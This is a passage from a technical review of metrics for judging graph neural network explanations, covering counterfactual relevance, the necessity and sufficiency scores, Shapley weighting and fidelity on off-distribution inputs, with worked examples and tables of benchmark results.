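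The worst factual explanation has the highest score in every row. At a distance of 0.01, its score μ is 0.85, even though its counterfactual lowers the probability only from 0.55 to about 0.548, which is too small a change to be a contrast. The exact factual explanation scores only 0.35, although its counterfactual lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55.

The output of some models does jump. A decision tree, for example, can give one probability for incomes up to a threshold and another above it. If the probability falls from 0.85 to 0.30 at the threshold, changing the income of an applicant just beside it by 0.01 standard deviations produces a μ of 1.80 / 0.01 = 180. A minimum distance would prevent such values, but the scores would then depend on the minimum the evaluator chose.

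### Reporting ν and μ together

Liu and colleagues address misleading μ values by reporting ν next to μ, which deals with the problem caused by the subtraction. The pair with μ = 4.66 also has ν = −0.70, which shows that its factual explanation is poor. A reversed pair also has a poor ν. If the report also gives the number of removed elements, a reader can recover the counterfactual's ν by multiplying μ by that number and subtracting the result from the factual explanation's ν. But ν doesn't show whether the label changed, and it doesn't correct the ranking when the divisor has pushed a joint cause down the list.

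When one pair has a better ν and another has a better μ, it is also unclear which to choose. Liu and colleagues use *Pareto optimality* to compare pairs. One pair dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. A pair is Pareto optimal if no other pair dominates it, and the set of such pairs is the Pareto front.

The GNN-MOExp algorithm needs only the model's outputs. It adds links in a fixed order so it never builds the same subgraph twice, and it abandons any branch that breaks the rules on size and cycles. It also skips nodes too far away for the model's layers to reach. The number of subgraphs grows exponentially in a network where every node links to every other, but most real networks are sparse.

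Each subgraph also serves as a counterfactual for the larger subgraphs built from it. Liu and colleagues mention no other source of counterfactuals. If there is none, the algorithm tests an explanation only by undoing its most recent additions, and it may never try removing the first link while keeping the rest.

GNN-MOExp picks the pair with the lowest sum of ranks, which is always Pareto optimal. If another pair dominated it, that pair would rank better on one score and no worse on the other, so its sum would be lower and the algorithm would have picked it. The algorithm saves time because it doesn't have to compare every pair with every other to find the Pareto front.

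However, being on the front guarantees little. The table shows six made-up pairs, each with an original probability of 0.90 and one removed element. The algorithm first receives only pairs 1 to 4, and then all six.

| Pair | Probability on factual and counterfactual | ν | μ | Rank sum among pairs 1 to 4 | Rank sum among all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
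| 2 | 0.85 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 1.80 | 2 + 2 = **4** | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 | 0.80 and 0.40 | −0.08 | 1.22 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| 4 | 0.55 and 0.02 | −0.70 | 4.66 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 = **5** |
| 5 | 0.48 and 0.03 | −0.96 | 3.98 | | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| 6 | 0.45 and 0.04 | −1.08 | 3.54 | | 6 + 3 = 9 |

Pairs 1, 2 and 4 are Pareto optimal, and pair 2 dominates pair 3. With only these four candidates, the algorithm picks pair 2, which seems right. Pairs 5 and 6 are worse than pair 4 on both scores, so there is no reason to choose them. But they rank above pair 2 on μ, and adding them makes the algorithm pick pair 4 instead.

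This is a known weakness of adding ranks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) demonstrates it for language model benchmarks, where adding Llama-2 to a comparison of accuracy, speed and output length changed the order of the other models. In GNN-MOExp, the neighbourhood and the size limit determine the candidates, so extra nodes that contribute only bad explanations could change which good one the user sees.

A weighted sum of ν and μ doesn't depend on irrelevant candidates, but it can't select every Pareto-optimal pair. For example, a seventh pair with a ν of −0.35 and a μ of 2.0 would be Pareto optimal, because it would beat pair 2 on μ and pair 4 on ν. The sum would rank it above pair 2 only if the weight on μ were more than 1.6 times the weight on ν, and above pair 4 only if the weight on μ were less than 0.14 times the weight on ν, so no choice of weights would select it.

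### Results on nine datasets

Liu and colleagues compared GNN-MOExp with eight other ways of choosing explanations. One picks the links with the largest *gradients*, meaning the links where a slight change would alter the model's output most. Another, which they call Shapley, searches for the removal with the highest counterfactual relevance. A third, MOEB, uses the same search as GNN-MOExp but picks the pair whose two ranks are closest to each other.

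The datasets cover citations, co-authorship, social networks and products that people buy together. For each dataset, the table compares GNN-MOExp with the method that has the highest average relevance.

| Dataset | Method with the highest μ | Its μ | Its ν | GNN-MOExp's μ | GNN-MOExp's ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Shapley | 0.615 | −0.256 | 0.467 | −0.049 |
| Citeseer | Shapley | 0.178 | −0.068 | 0.159 | −0.039 |
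| PubMed | Shapley | 0.330 | −0.129 | 0.248 | −0.010 |
| Musae-Facebook | MOEB | 1.260 | −1.313 | 0.806 | −0.199 |
| Musae-GitHub | gradient | 0.527 | below −0.220 | 0.213 | −0.005 |
| Amazon-Computer | MOEB | 0.312 | −0.298 | 0.215 | −0.031 |
| Amazon-Photo | MOEB | 0.377 | −0.339 | 0.277 | −0.034 |
| Coauthor-Computer | gradient | 0.568 | −0.745 | 0.263 | −0.038 |
| Coauthor-Physics | gradient | 0.534 | −0.720 | 0.206 | −0.035 |

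GNN-MOExp has the best ν on all nine datasets but never the best μ, which Shapley, MOEB and the gradient method each achieve on three datasets. It beats the other five alternatives, including GNNExplainer, on both averages on every dataset. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that it dominates the single-objective methods on both metrics.

The results on Coauthor-Computer, a network of 18,333 authors in 13 classes, are the clearest evidence against judging explanations by μ alone. The gradient method has the highest μ of all nine methods but the worst ν, at −0.745. In a model with two classes, that ν would correspond to a fall from 0.90 to about 0.54, while GNN-MOExp's ν of −0.038 would correspond to a fall from 0.90 to about 0.83. MOEB and Shapley also have a higher μ than GNN-MOExp, at 0.457 and 0.268. Explanations built from randomly weighted links have a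 ν of −0.216, so they preserve the original prediction much better than the gradient method, yet their μ is only 0.183.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to what gradients measure. Altering the links with the largest gradients is the most effective way to change the prediction, but those links together don't form a subgraph that reproduces it. Liu and colleagues rule out the gradient method and MOEB because people in their user study tended to reject explanations with a poor ν.

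Some of the high values may come from reversed pairs. The paper defines counterfactual relevance as the absolute value of μ, so the averages probably ignore the sign. In a reversed pair, the absolute value can't exceed the size of the factual explanation's ν, because the counterfactual's ν is at best zero. For GNN-MOExp on Coauthor-Computer, reversed pairs can therefore account for at most 0.038 of the average of 0.263. For the gradient method, the limit is 0.745, which is more than its average of 0.568. The limit also exceeds the average for MOEB on Musae-Facebook, whose relevance of 1.260 is the highest in the comparison.

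Liu and colleagues also checked whether GNN-MOExp's explanations change when the model's behaviour does. They added links to the classified node or altered the weights of the last layer, then measured how many nodes in the explanation changed. The explanations changed more when the predicted class changed than when it stayed the same, as they should. A method that selects explanations by rerunning the model is almost certain to pass this test, so the result is little evidence of whether ν and μ are the right scores to select by.

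### Choosing among several metrics

Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, let the user set the balance among three scores and search for GNN explanations using their weighted sum. Fidelity is a harmonic mean of the same type as the characterization score. Interpretability measures whether the explanation contains patterns familiar to the user, and stability measures whether it survives small changes to the graph.

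Verma and colleagues found that the interpretability and fidelity scores conflict on some data and not on others. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, they used a library of twenty chemical patterns. Within a range, shifting weight from interpretability to fidelity raised fidelity and lowered interpretability. Once fidelity had about 64% of the combined weight, adding more made the explanations less familiar without raising fidelity. In BA-2Motif, an artificial dataset, one of two planted shapes determines the label, and the library contains exactly those shapes. The most familiar subgraph is therefore also the most faithful, and the two scores rise together. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted sum can't reach every Pareto optimal explanation.

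Another option is to show the user several Pareto optimal explanations. *P²CE* (2026) does this for counterfactuals on tabular data, using the average change, the largest change and the number of features changed. It compares sets of counterfactuals by *hypervolume*, the share of the space of possible scores that lies between the Pareto front and the worst observed result. An older method, MAPOCAM, had the largest hypervolume in every test, with P²CE close behind. But some of MAPOCAM's counterfactuals were outliers that did not resemble real cases in the data, and P²CE avoids such outliers. A larger hypervolume can therefore come from options that a user should not take.

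Evaluators often compare explanation methods by averaging their ranks over many metrics. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 methods and 17 metrics on models that read scanned documents. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the change in output, ranked best overall. Several faithfulness metrics ranked the methods similarly, but infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others, and Saifullah and colleagues call them unreliable.

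A lack of correlation alone wouldn't justify that verdict, since metrics that test different claims about the model can give different results. The two metrics also did not statistically distinguish the methods, which is better evidence against them. Correlations also depend on whether results are pooled across datasets and models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric whose correlation with infidelity was only 0.12 when all datasets and models were pooled. It was 0.43 within a single dataset and model, which is the setting where someone has to choose a method. The new metric's correlation with another established metric was 0.63 when pooled and 0.45 within a single dataset and model.

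Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that anyone who introduces a metric should fill in a standard form. They would state how a method could score well without being any better, when the metric is known to fail, and which property takes priority if the metric conflicts with others. A method could score well on counterfactual relevance with a poor factual explanation if its counterfactual had close to zero probability. Liu and colleagues in effect give priority to ν, since they exclude methods with a poor ν however high their relevance. But they set no cut-off for ν, and Dembinsky and colleagues list ways of combining metrics among the field's open questions.

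## Removing evidence from the explanation or from the whole input

Counterfactual relevance compares the factual explanation with a smaller part of it, so both inputs lack everything outside the explanation. Measures of necessity delete evidence from the full input, and the results can conflict. In the citation example, the pair {a, c} and {c} has a high μ of 1.80, but deleting paper a from the full input doesn't change the model's decision.

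| Starting input | Deleted | What remains | Probability of "databases" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the explanation {a, c} | a | {c} | 0.30 | other |
| the full input {a, b, c} | a | {b, c} | 0.85 | databases |
| the full input {a, b, c} | a and c | {b} | 0.80 | databases |

The model would therefore have chosen the same label without paper a. Deleting the whole explanation doesn't change the label either, because paper b is enough to support it. The pair shows only that a would matter if b were missing. This still helps a developer who wants to know whether the model treats a as evidence for "databases". But if an author disputed the label and had the citation of a removed, the label would stay the same.

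### Backup causes

Paper b is a *backup cause*, something that would have produced the outcome if another cause had been absent. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses Joseph Halpern's theory of causation to distinguish two kinds of cause. A feature is a *but-for cause* if changing it alone changes the model's output. It is an *actual cause* if, for some setting of the other features, its present value gives the original output and another value does not.

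In their example, a model outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. Suppose all three features equal 1, so the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and changes the output, so x₁ is a but-for cause. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.5, which keeps the output at 1, so x₂ is not a but-for cause. But if x₃ were already 0, setting x₂ to 0 would lower the sum from 0.5 to 0.4 and change the output, so x₂ is an actual cause, with x₃ as its backup.

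Paper a is likewise an actual cause of the label "databases" but not a but-for cause. The pair {a, c} and {c} shows that a is an actual cause, because once b is deleted, deleting a changes the label. In any pair where the factual explanation keeps the original label and removing a single element changes it, that element is an actual cause.

Actual causation is a weak claim when the explanation method can select which other evidence to delete. Suppose a paper has twenty links, each enough on its own for the label. Each link could be the removed element in a pair with a high μ, even though deleting any nineteen from the full input would leave the label unchanged.

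Mothilal and colleagues tested whether the features ranked highest by LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, were necessary or sufficient for a model's output. To test necessity, they varied only one feature and searched for counterfactuals, which are inputs that produce a different output. To test sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and varied the others. On datasets about income and credit, varying everything except the top three features produced more counterfactuals than varying any of the top three, partly because there were more of the other features to vary. But on a hospital dataset with over 200 features, varying LIME's third-ranked feature alone produced more counterfactuals than varying its first-ranked feature alone, a difference that the number of features varied can't explain.

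### Sufficiency and necessity as frequencies

Tan and colleagues turned the two tests into scores for an explanation method. For each input x, the method returns an explanation S, and f is the model's label:

PS = share of inputs for which f(S) = f(x)

PN = share of inputs for which f(x without S) ≠ f(x)

F_NS = 2 × PN × PS / (PN + PS)

PS stands for "probability of sufficiency" and PN for "probability of necessity". F_NS is their harmonic mean. *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation* (2021), from part of the same research group, had already used all three scores for recommender systems. One of its examples shows why a large contribution differs from necessity. A phone's screen contributes 18 of the 42 points that put the phone at the top of a user's list, and its battery contributes 15. But the user cares most about batteries, so a slightly worse battery is the smallest change that removes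 the phone from the list.

Many studies of GNNs report *Fidelity+* and *Fidelity−* instead. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines Fidelity+ as the share of inputs whose label changes when the explanation is removed. Fidelity− is the share whose label changes when only the explanation remains, so lower is better. Fidelity+ is therefore PN, and Fidelity− is 1 − PS. The characterization score, which is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, equals F_NS, and Fidelity+ − Fidelity− equals PN + PS − 1.

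The same formulas can use the drop in the original label's probability, which allows scores for a single input. To compare explanations in the citation example, suppose the model gives "databases" a probability of 0.88 on {a, b}, 0.80 on {a} and 0.20 when no links remain.

| Explanation | μ for removing a | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Difference | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} | 1.80 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
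| {a, b} | 0.08 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The rankings are opposite. The explanation {a, b} contains both papers that support the label, so removing a from it changes little and μ is low. Removing both papers raises μ only to 1.25 because the divisor is two. The explanation {a, c} has a higher μ because it omits b, the other supporting paper. Searching for a high μ can therefore favour an explanation that leaves out half of the supporting evidence.

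PN treats the whole explanation as one block, so {a, b, c} would pass the necessity test just as {a, b} does, although c isn't needed. Both tests also use inputs with large parts missing, which the model may handle badly.

### The CF² method and its results

Tan and colleagues' own method, CF², searches for a small explanation that passes both tests. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every link and feature, and keeps those with a weight above 0.5. The search minimises the sum of the weights plus two penalties. Write p for the probability of the original label and r for that of the most probable other label:

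sufficiency penalty = max(0, 0.5 + r − p), computed on S alone

necessity penalty = max(0, 0.5 + p − r), computed on x without S

The sufficiency penalty is zero once the original label leads by 0.5 on the explanation alone, and the necessity penalty is zero once another label leads by 0.5 after the explanation is removed from the input. In the citation example, neither {a, c} nor {a, b} has a sufficiency penalty, but the necessity penalty is 1.10 for {a, c} and 0.10 for {a, b}. Both sets contain two links, so CF² would rank {a, b} higher.

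The clearest results come from Mutag₀, a set of 2,301 molecules that Tan and colleagues selected from a larger collection. It contains 448 mutagenic molecules with a nitrobenzene group and 1,853 non-mutagenic ones without it, so the presence of nitrobenzene perfectly separates the classes. The table's last column gives the possible range, calculated from PN and PS, for the share of explanations that passed both tests.

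| Method | Average number of links | PN | PS | F_NS | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.72 | 96.26% | 7.48% | 13.88% | 3.74–7.48% |
| GNNExplainer | 15.00 | 71.79% | 97.44% | 82.67% | 69.23–71.79% |
| Gem | 15.00 | 83.01% | 76.42% | 79.58% | 59.43–76.42% |
| CF² | 14.95 | 97.44% | 100% | 98.70% | 97.44% |

CF-GNNExplainer searches for the fewest deletions that change the label. It nearly always succeeds, but the deleted links rarely produce the original label by themselves. Judged by validity alone, it would look almost as good as CF². GNNExplainer searches for a part that preserves the prediction, but more than a quarter of its explanations can be removed without changing the label.

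The lower end of the range is PN + PS − 1, which is also Fidelity+ − Fidelity−. The upper end is the smaller of PN and PS, because every explanation that passes both tests counts toward both scores. F_NS is never below that upper end, so it tends to overstate how often a method's explanations pass both tests. GNNExplainer's F_NS is 82.67%, but at most 71.79% of its explanations are both sufficient and necessary. Evaluators can find the exact share by running both tests on every input and counting the explanations that pass both.

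The benchmark also favours CF², which optimises almost exactly what PN and PS measure. On Tree-Cycles, an artificial dataset, all four methods had a PN of 100%, so only PS could distinguish them. One printed result appears to be wrong. For feature explanations on Citeseer, GNNExplainer's PN of 71.64% and PS of 99.50% give an F_NS of 83.30%, not the reported 72.79%. CF² scored 83.60%, so its lead is 0.3 percentage points rather than 10.8.

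### Pearl's probabilities of causation

Tan and colleagues took the names of PN and PS from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, where they have different definitions. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, restate them:

Pearl's necessity = P(the outcome would be absent without the cause, given that both are present)

Pearl's sufficiency = P(the outcome would be present with the cause, given that both are absent)

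Suppose Alice took an aspirin and has no headache. The necessity of the aspirin is the probability that she would have a headache if she hadn't taken it. Its sufficiency is the probability that taking an aspirin would have prevented the headache of someone who didn't take one.

Watson and colleagues add a third pair of definitions. Their probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with the factor that also have the outcome, and their probability of necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the factor. They compare these to precision and recall, two standard classifier metrics.

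All these quantities take different values in a made-up set of 100 papers. Forty of the papers cite paper a, and the model labels all of them "databases". Of the 60 that don't cite a, the model labels 20 "databases" and 40 "other". The explanation is always the citation of a.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PN, Tan and colleagues | the 40 papers citing a that lose the label when the citation goes | 10/40 = 0.25 |
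| Necessity, Pearl | the same papers | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| PS, Tan and colleagues | the 40 papers citing a that keep the label with no other links | 36/40 = 0.90 |
| Sufficiency, Pearl | the 40 "other" papers that become "databases" when they gain the citation | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| Probability of sufficiency, Watson and colleagues | the 40 papers citing a that have the label | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| Probability of necessity, Watson and colleagues | the 60 "databases" papers that cite a | 40/60 = 0.67 |

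PN matches Pearl's necessity here only because every paper has the same explanation. In the CF² benchmark, each molecule has its own explanation, so PN measures how often a method's choices pass a test, not how necessary any particular cause is. PS differs more from Pearl's sufficiency because it starts with inputs that already have the label and removes the other evidence. Pearl's version adds the cause to inputs without the label and leaves everything else in place, so a paper with many links to work on robotics may keep its existing label after gaining a citation of a.

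Part of an input can be enough to produce a decision on its own, yet not guarantee that decision when other parts are present. Watson and colleagues tested a sentiment model on the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched", which it correctly labelled negative. When a placeholder replaced every word except "even", the label was still negative. But replacing only "choose" changed the label to positive, although "even" was still there.

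Watson and colleagues' definitions handle backup causes well. Their algorithm, LENS, lists every smallest factor whose sufficiency exceeds a threshold and reports the necessity of the whole list. In the citation example, six of the eight combinations of links receive the label "databases", and all six include a or b. LENS would list a and b as separate sufficient factors. If every combination is equally likely, the necessity of a alone is 4/6, and that of the full list is 1. Unlike μ and PN, the list shows that there are two routes to the label. However, LENS checks every combination of features, so it is practical only for small numbers of them. For a spam filter, Watson and colleagues reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

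Yao and Zhao (2026), in *RACE*, use the same two label tests as Tan and colleagues but call the results "necessity fidelity" and "sufficiency fidelity". They present these as descriptions and make claims about causal probabilities only on artificial data where they know what generated the outcomes. They also refuse to multiply the two into a joint probability, which is sensible because multiplying assumes that passing one test is independent of passing the other. If half of the explanations pass each test, the product is 0.25, but the share that pass both could be anything from zero to one half.

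### Optimising a bound on the joint probability

Cai and colleagues do aim for a joint probability. They want explanations with a high *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), the probability that the label stays with the explanation and changes without it. Their method, NSEG, maximises a lower bound:

PNS ≥ P(label stays with S) + P(label changes without S) − 1

This holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. The bound is exact under *monotonicity*, meaning there is no case in which the label changes with the explanation but stays the same without it.

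Bounds like this come from settings where nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. In a medical trial, suppose half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The treatment might have no effect on anyone, or it might cure half of the patients and harm the other half. PNS could therefore be anything from zero to 0.5. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) shows that further independence assumptions give a unique value. If a patient's result with treatment were independent of the result without it, PNS here would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This independence is plausible only if the researchers can observe everything else that affects recovery.

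A trained GNN is an easier case because an evaluator can run it on both altered versions of the same input. Galhotra and Halpern note that the calculation is straightforward when fixed equations determine every outcome. Cai and colleagues need a bound because they treat the model's class probabilities as the chances of each label. For {a, c}, deleting the explanation leaves b, and the bound is 0.85 + 0.20 − 1 = 0.05. For {a, b}, it is 0.88 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.58. These values are differences in the model's confidence, equal to Fidelity+ − Fidelity− in the earlier table, and calling them probabilities of causation adds no information.

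Cai and colleagues' formula also defines "without S" more broadly than a single deletion. It averages over all sets of links other than S, which, read literally, include the full input. With equal weights, the bound is 0.17 for {a, c} and 0.21 for {a, b}, so averaging nearly removes the difference between a redundant explanation and a necessary one. In practice, NSEG reverses its link weights and adds random noise, which keeps the samples closer to a single deletion.

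On Mutagenicity, the collection from which Mutag₀ comes, the version of NSEG that explains only links had a characterization score of 98.56%, compared with 97.86% for CF². On BA-Shapes, an artificial dataset, this version scored 86.94% and CF² scored 43.68%. But these scores depend on whether the evaluator uses the learned weights directly or first rounds them to keep or delete each link. On Tree-Cycles, the version that explains both links and features scored 100% with the weights and 35.15% after rounding. Users normally see the rounded explanation, not the weighted one that scored 100%.

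Yao and Zhao obtained very different results when they adapted NSEG's objective to graphs with several types of links, such as shared authors and shared keywords. The adapted method's deletions changed at most 0.2% of the labels on three datasets. Yao and Zhao attribute this to the objective, which doesn't directly reward a change of label. Their model may also contribute, because it has a separate path for each paper's own features, which deleting links doesn't affect. The model could rely on those features whichever links are deleted.

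Yao and Zhao's main experiment supports this. They tried every combination of link types and recorded whether deleting all links of those types changed the label. No combination changed it for 82% of the correctly classified papers in ACM, a dataset of computer science papers; 66% in a version of Cora; and 83% in ogbn-mag, a larger academic network. They report these failures instead of giving every paper an explanation. A method that optimised μ would still return a pair for each of these papers, because it can delete the other evidence first.

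They also found labels that changed when they deleted some link types but not when they deleted all of them. On ACM, deleting some combination of types changed 18% of the labels, while deleting every type changed only 14%. For example, a paper's text and shared authors might suggest databases, while its shared keywords suggest robotics. Deleting the author links could change the label to robotics, and deleting the keyword links as well could change it back to databases. It is therefore not safe to assume monotonicity, since deleting more links can undo a change.

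### Confounders

To support their warning about confounders, Liu and colleagues cite Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, which calculates the effect of setting X to x when a variable Z influences both X and the outcome Y:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values z

The notation do(x) means that someone sets X to x rather than merely observing it. Suppose half of all papers have text about databases, and 80% of these cite paper a, compared with 20% of the rest. The model reads only the text. It labels 90% of the papers with database text "databases" and 10% of the others. Among papers that cite a, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% have the label, compared with 26% of those that don't. The citation seems important, but adjusting for the text gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% in both cases, so the citation has no effect on the label.

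The deletions used to compute μ avoid this problem because they leave the paper's text unchanged. Cai and colleagues represent a GNN as a causal model and conclude that the effect of setting the graph's links, with the features held fixed, is the GNN's output on the altered graph. Averaging over other papers' features to adjust for every confounder, as Liu and colleagues recommend, would not explain the decision about this paper.

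Confounding and other causal links between features matter when someone uses an explanation to plan a change in the real world. Watson and colleagues searched for ways to reverse a credit model's negative prediction for a man aged 23. When they treated the features as independent, the options included a more skilled job and a shorter loan. When they added assumed causal links between the features, being 24 became an option, because changing age then also changed other features. They set the sufficiency threshold to zero in this example, so this result doesn't show that waiting a year would be likely to work.

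### The connection to Shapley values

A Shapley value is a weighted average of what a feature adds to every possible group of the other features. With d features in total, a group S has weight |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!, which gives every group size the same total weight. Watson and colleagues show that the usual Shapley value measures how much a feature adds, on average, to a group's sufficiency. Liu and colleagues use ν as the measure of sufficiency, so μ is a gain in sufficiency, even though it comes from a counterfactual.

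Liu and colleagues instead average μ with equal weights and call the result a Shapley value. The table compares the two sets of weights for paper a.

| Papers already present | Gain in ν from adding a | Shapley weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.427 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| b | 0.077 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| c | 1.804 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| b and c | 0.023 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The Shapley value of a is 1.13, and its Banzhaf value, the average with equal weights, is 1.08. Paper b has the same values as a, and paper c has 0.25 and 0.20. The three Shapley values add up to 2.51, exactly the gain in ν from no links to the full input, while the Banzhaf values add up to only 2.37. In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term *completeness* for values adding up to the full gain, and design a GNN for which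 a related method achieves it without approximation. Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't have the completeness property.

The choice of weights matters more in larger neighbourhoods. If a paper has twenty other links, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/21 to removing link a from the full input. Equal weighting gives that removal a weight of less than one millionth, so the resulting average barely reflects whether the model needed a.

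Liu and colleagues' limits on explanations also rule out many groups, so even the term "Banzhaf value" is only approximate. If an explanation can have at most three nodes, including the classified paper, the group {a, b, c} is too large. The average for a then rises from 1.08 to 1.44, because it no longer includes the case where a is removed from the full input, leaving b and c, and the gain is only 0.023.

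## Scoring a model on incomplete inputs it was not trained on

To calculate μ, an evaluator runs the model on two fragments of the input, the factual explanation and a smaller piece of it. Most models are trained only on complete inputs, so a fragment is often *off-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. If the prediction changes on a fragment, the cause may be the missing evidence or only the fragment's difference from the training data.

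*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2023) gives an example from MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules. The accepted explanation for many mutagenic molecules is a nitro group, which has only two bonds, joining a nitrogen atom to two oxygens. A model trained on whole molecules, which are much larger, may label these two bonds harmless on their own, even if they are the reason it labels the whole molecule mutagenic.

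Amara, El-Assady and Ying (*GInX-Eval*, 2023) found this pattern in a GNN trained on MUTAG. The network's internal representations of explanations for toxic molecules were closer to those of whole non-toxic molecules, and the network labelled these explanations non-toxic. In another test, they deleted links in the worst possible order, starting with the irrelevant ones. Accuracy should have stayed the same at first, but it fell.

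A model's output on an unfamiliar input is still a fact about the model, and it can be correct. Zheng and colleagues construct a case where a graph is positive if it contains a ring through all its nodes and also has enough links overall. A model that follows this rule perfectly labels the ring alone negative, because it has too few links, and also labels the graph without the ring negative. The fidelity difference, Fidelity+ − Fidelity−, is therefore zero for the ring. The ring is indeed not sufficient for a positive label, but a score of zero does not reflect its importance in the data, where almost every graph has enough links and the ring is what separates positive graphs from negative ones.

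Both inputs used to compute μ are fragments, so the effects of their unfamiliarity can partly cancel out, but this doesn't make μ reliable. Suppose the original probability is 0.90 and the model gives every small fragment a probability of 0.30. Both values of ν are then −1.83, and μ is zero however much the removed link matters in the full input. If only the counterfactual is small enough to get this 0.30 score, μ is high even for an irrelevant link.

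Researchers have proposed several remedies, but no published study seems to have applied them to μ. The effects on μ described below are therefore calculated from its formula, not measured in experiments.

### Removing only a little at a time

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, *robust fidelity*, keeps the altered graphs close to the original. To test necessity, the evaluator removes each link in the explanation with a probability of 0.1 and keeps all the other links. To test sufficiency, the evaluator keeps the explanation and removes each of the other links with a probability of 0.1. The evaluator averages the drop in the label's probability over 50 random draws for each test, then subtracts the sufficiency average from the necessity average. Removing the whole explanation in the first test and everything else in the second would give the ordinary fidelity difference. Removing nothing would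 keep every input realistic but give every explanation a score of zero.

They compared the two versions on individual graphs from MUTAG and BA-2motifs, the artificial dataset with planted shapes. For each graph, they scored the correct explanation and an adversarial one, chosen to score well despite differing from the correct one by ten edits.

| Graph and explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Difference | Robust Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity− | Robust difference |
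|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs, correct | −0.012 | −0.036 | 0.024 | 0.169 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| BA-2motifs, adversarial | −0.010 | −0.052 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.103 | −0.095 |
| MUTAG, correct | 0.619 | 0.627 | −0.008 | 0.092 | 0.303 | −0.211 |
| MUTAG, adversarial | 0.697 | −0.030 | 0.727 | 0.056 | 0.352 | −0.296 |

On BA-2motifs, the ordinary difference favours the adversarial explanation, 0.042 to 0.024, while the robust difference clearly favours the correct one. The ordinary difference makes a far larger error on MUTAG, where keeping only the correct explanation lowers the label's probability by 0.627 and keeping only the adversarial one slightly raises it. If the original probability were 0.95, ν would be −2.31 for the correct explanation and −0.03 for the adversarial one, so the factual half of μ would also favour the adversarial explanation.

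The robust version ranks the MUTAG explanations correctly but gives both a negative score, so the sign alone doesn't identify a good explanation. It is also less certain which MUTAG explanation is correct, because the reference is the chemical group that people expect the model to use, and this model's test accuracy was only 81%. An explanation that passes both ordinary tests might describe something the model does use.

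In a wider test, Zheng and colleagues damaged correct explanations by removing some of their links and adding irrelevant ones. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases, so the ideal rank correlation between score and damage is −1. They tested two common GNN designs, GCN and GIN, on four datasets. In seven of the eight combinations, the robust difference had a correlation of −0.99 or lower, while the ordinary difference ranged from 0.11 to −1.00.

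In the eighth case, GIN on the artificial dataset Tree-Grid, both versions had a correlation of +1.00, so they ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this task. But its test accuracy was 97%, higher than GCN's 94%, so it may be more likely that GIN doesn't use the grid shape as they assumed.

Robust fidelity tests the model without changing it. Its repeated draws took between 4 and 17 times as long as the ordinary calculation. A more serious problem is that small removals rarely destroy a small explanation. With two links and a removal probability of 0.1, both links survive in 81% of draws. If either link is enough for the label, only the 1% of draws that remove both can show that the pair is necessary.

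A robust version of μ would restore most of the links outside the explanation before comparing the two inputs. In the citation example, the factual explanation is {a, c}, the counterfactual is {c}, and the missing paper is b. The table shows the average μ when the evaluator restores b to both inputs with a given probability.

| Probability of restoring b | μ for removing a |
|---|---|
| 0 (the original μ) | 1.80 |
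| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 1 (removing a from the full input) | 0.02 |

The inputs become more realistic down the table, but the question also changes from what a contributes without its backup, b, to what it contributes with b present. An evaluator can't tell from the fall in μ how much is due to more reliable predictions and how much to the presence of b.

### Retraining the model on altered inputs

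Another approach is to train a model on the altered inputs. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) for image models in 2019. In every image, the evaluator deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, then trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the new model is less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace.

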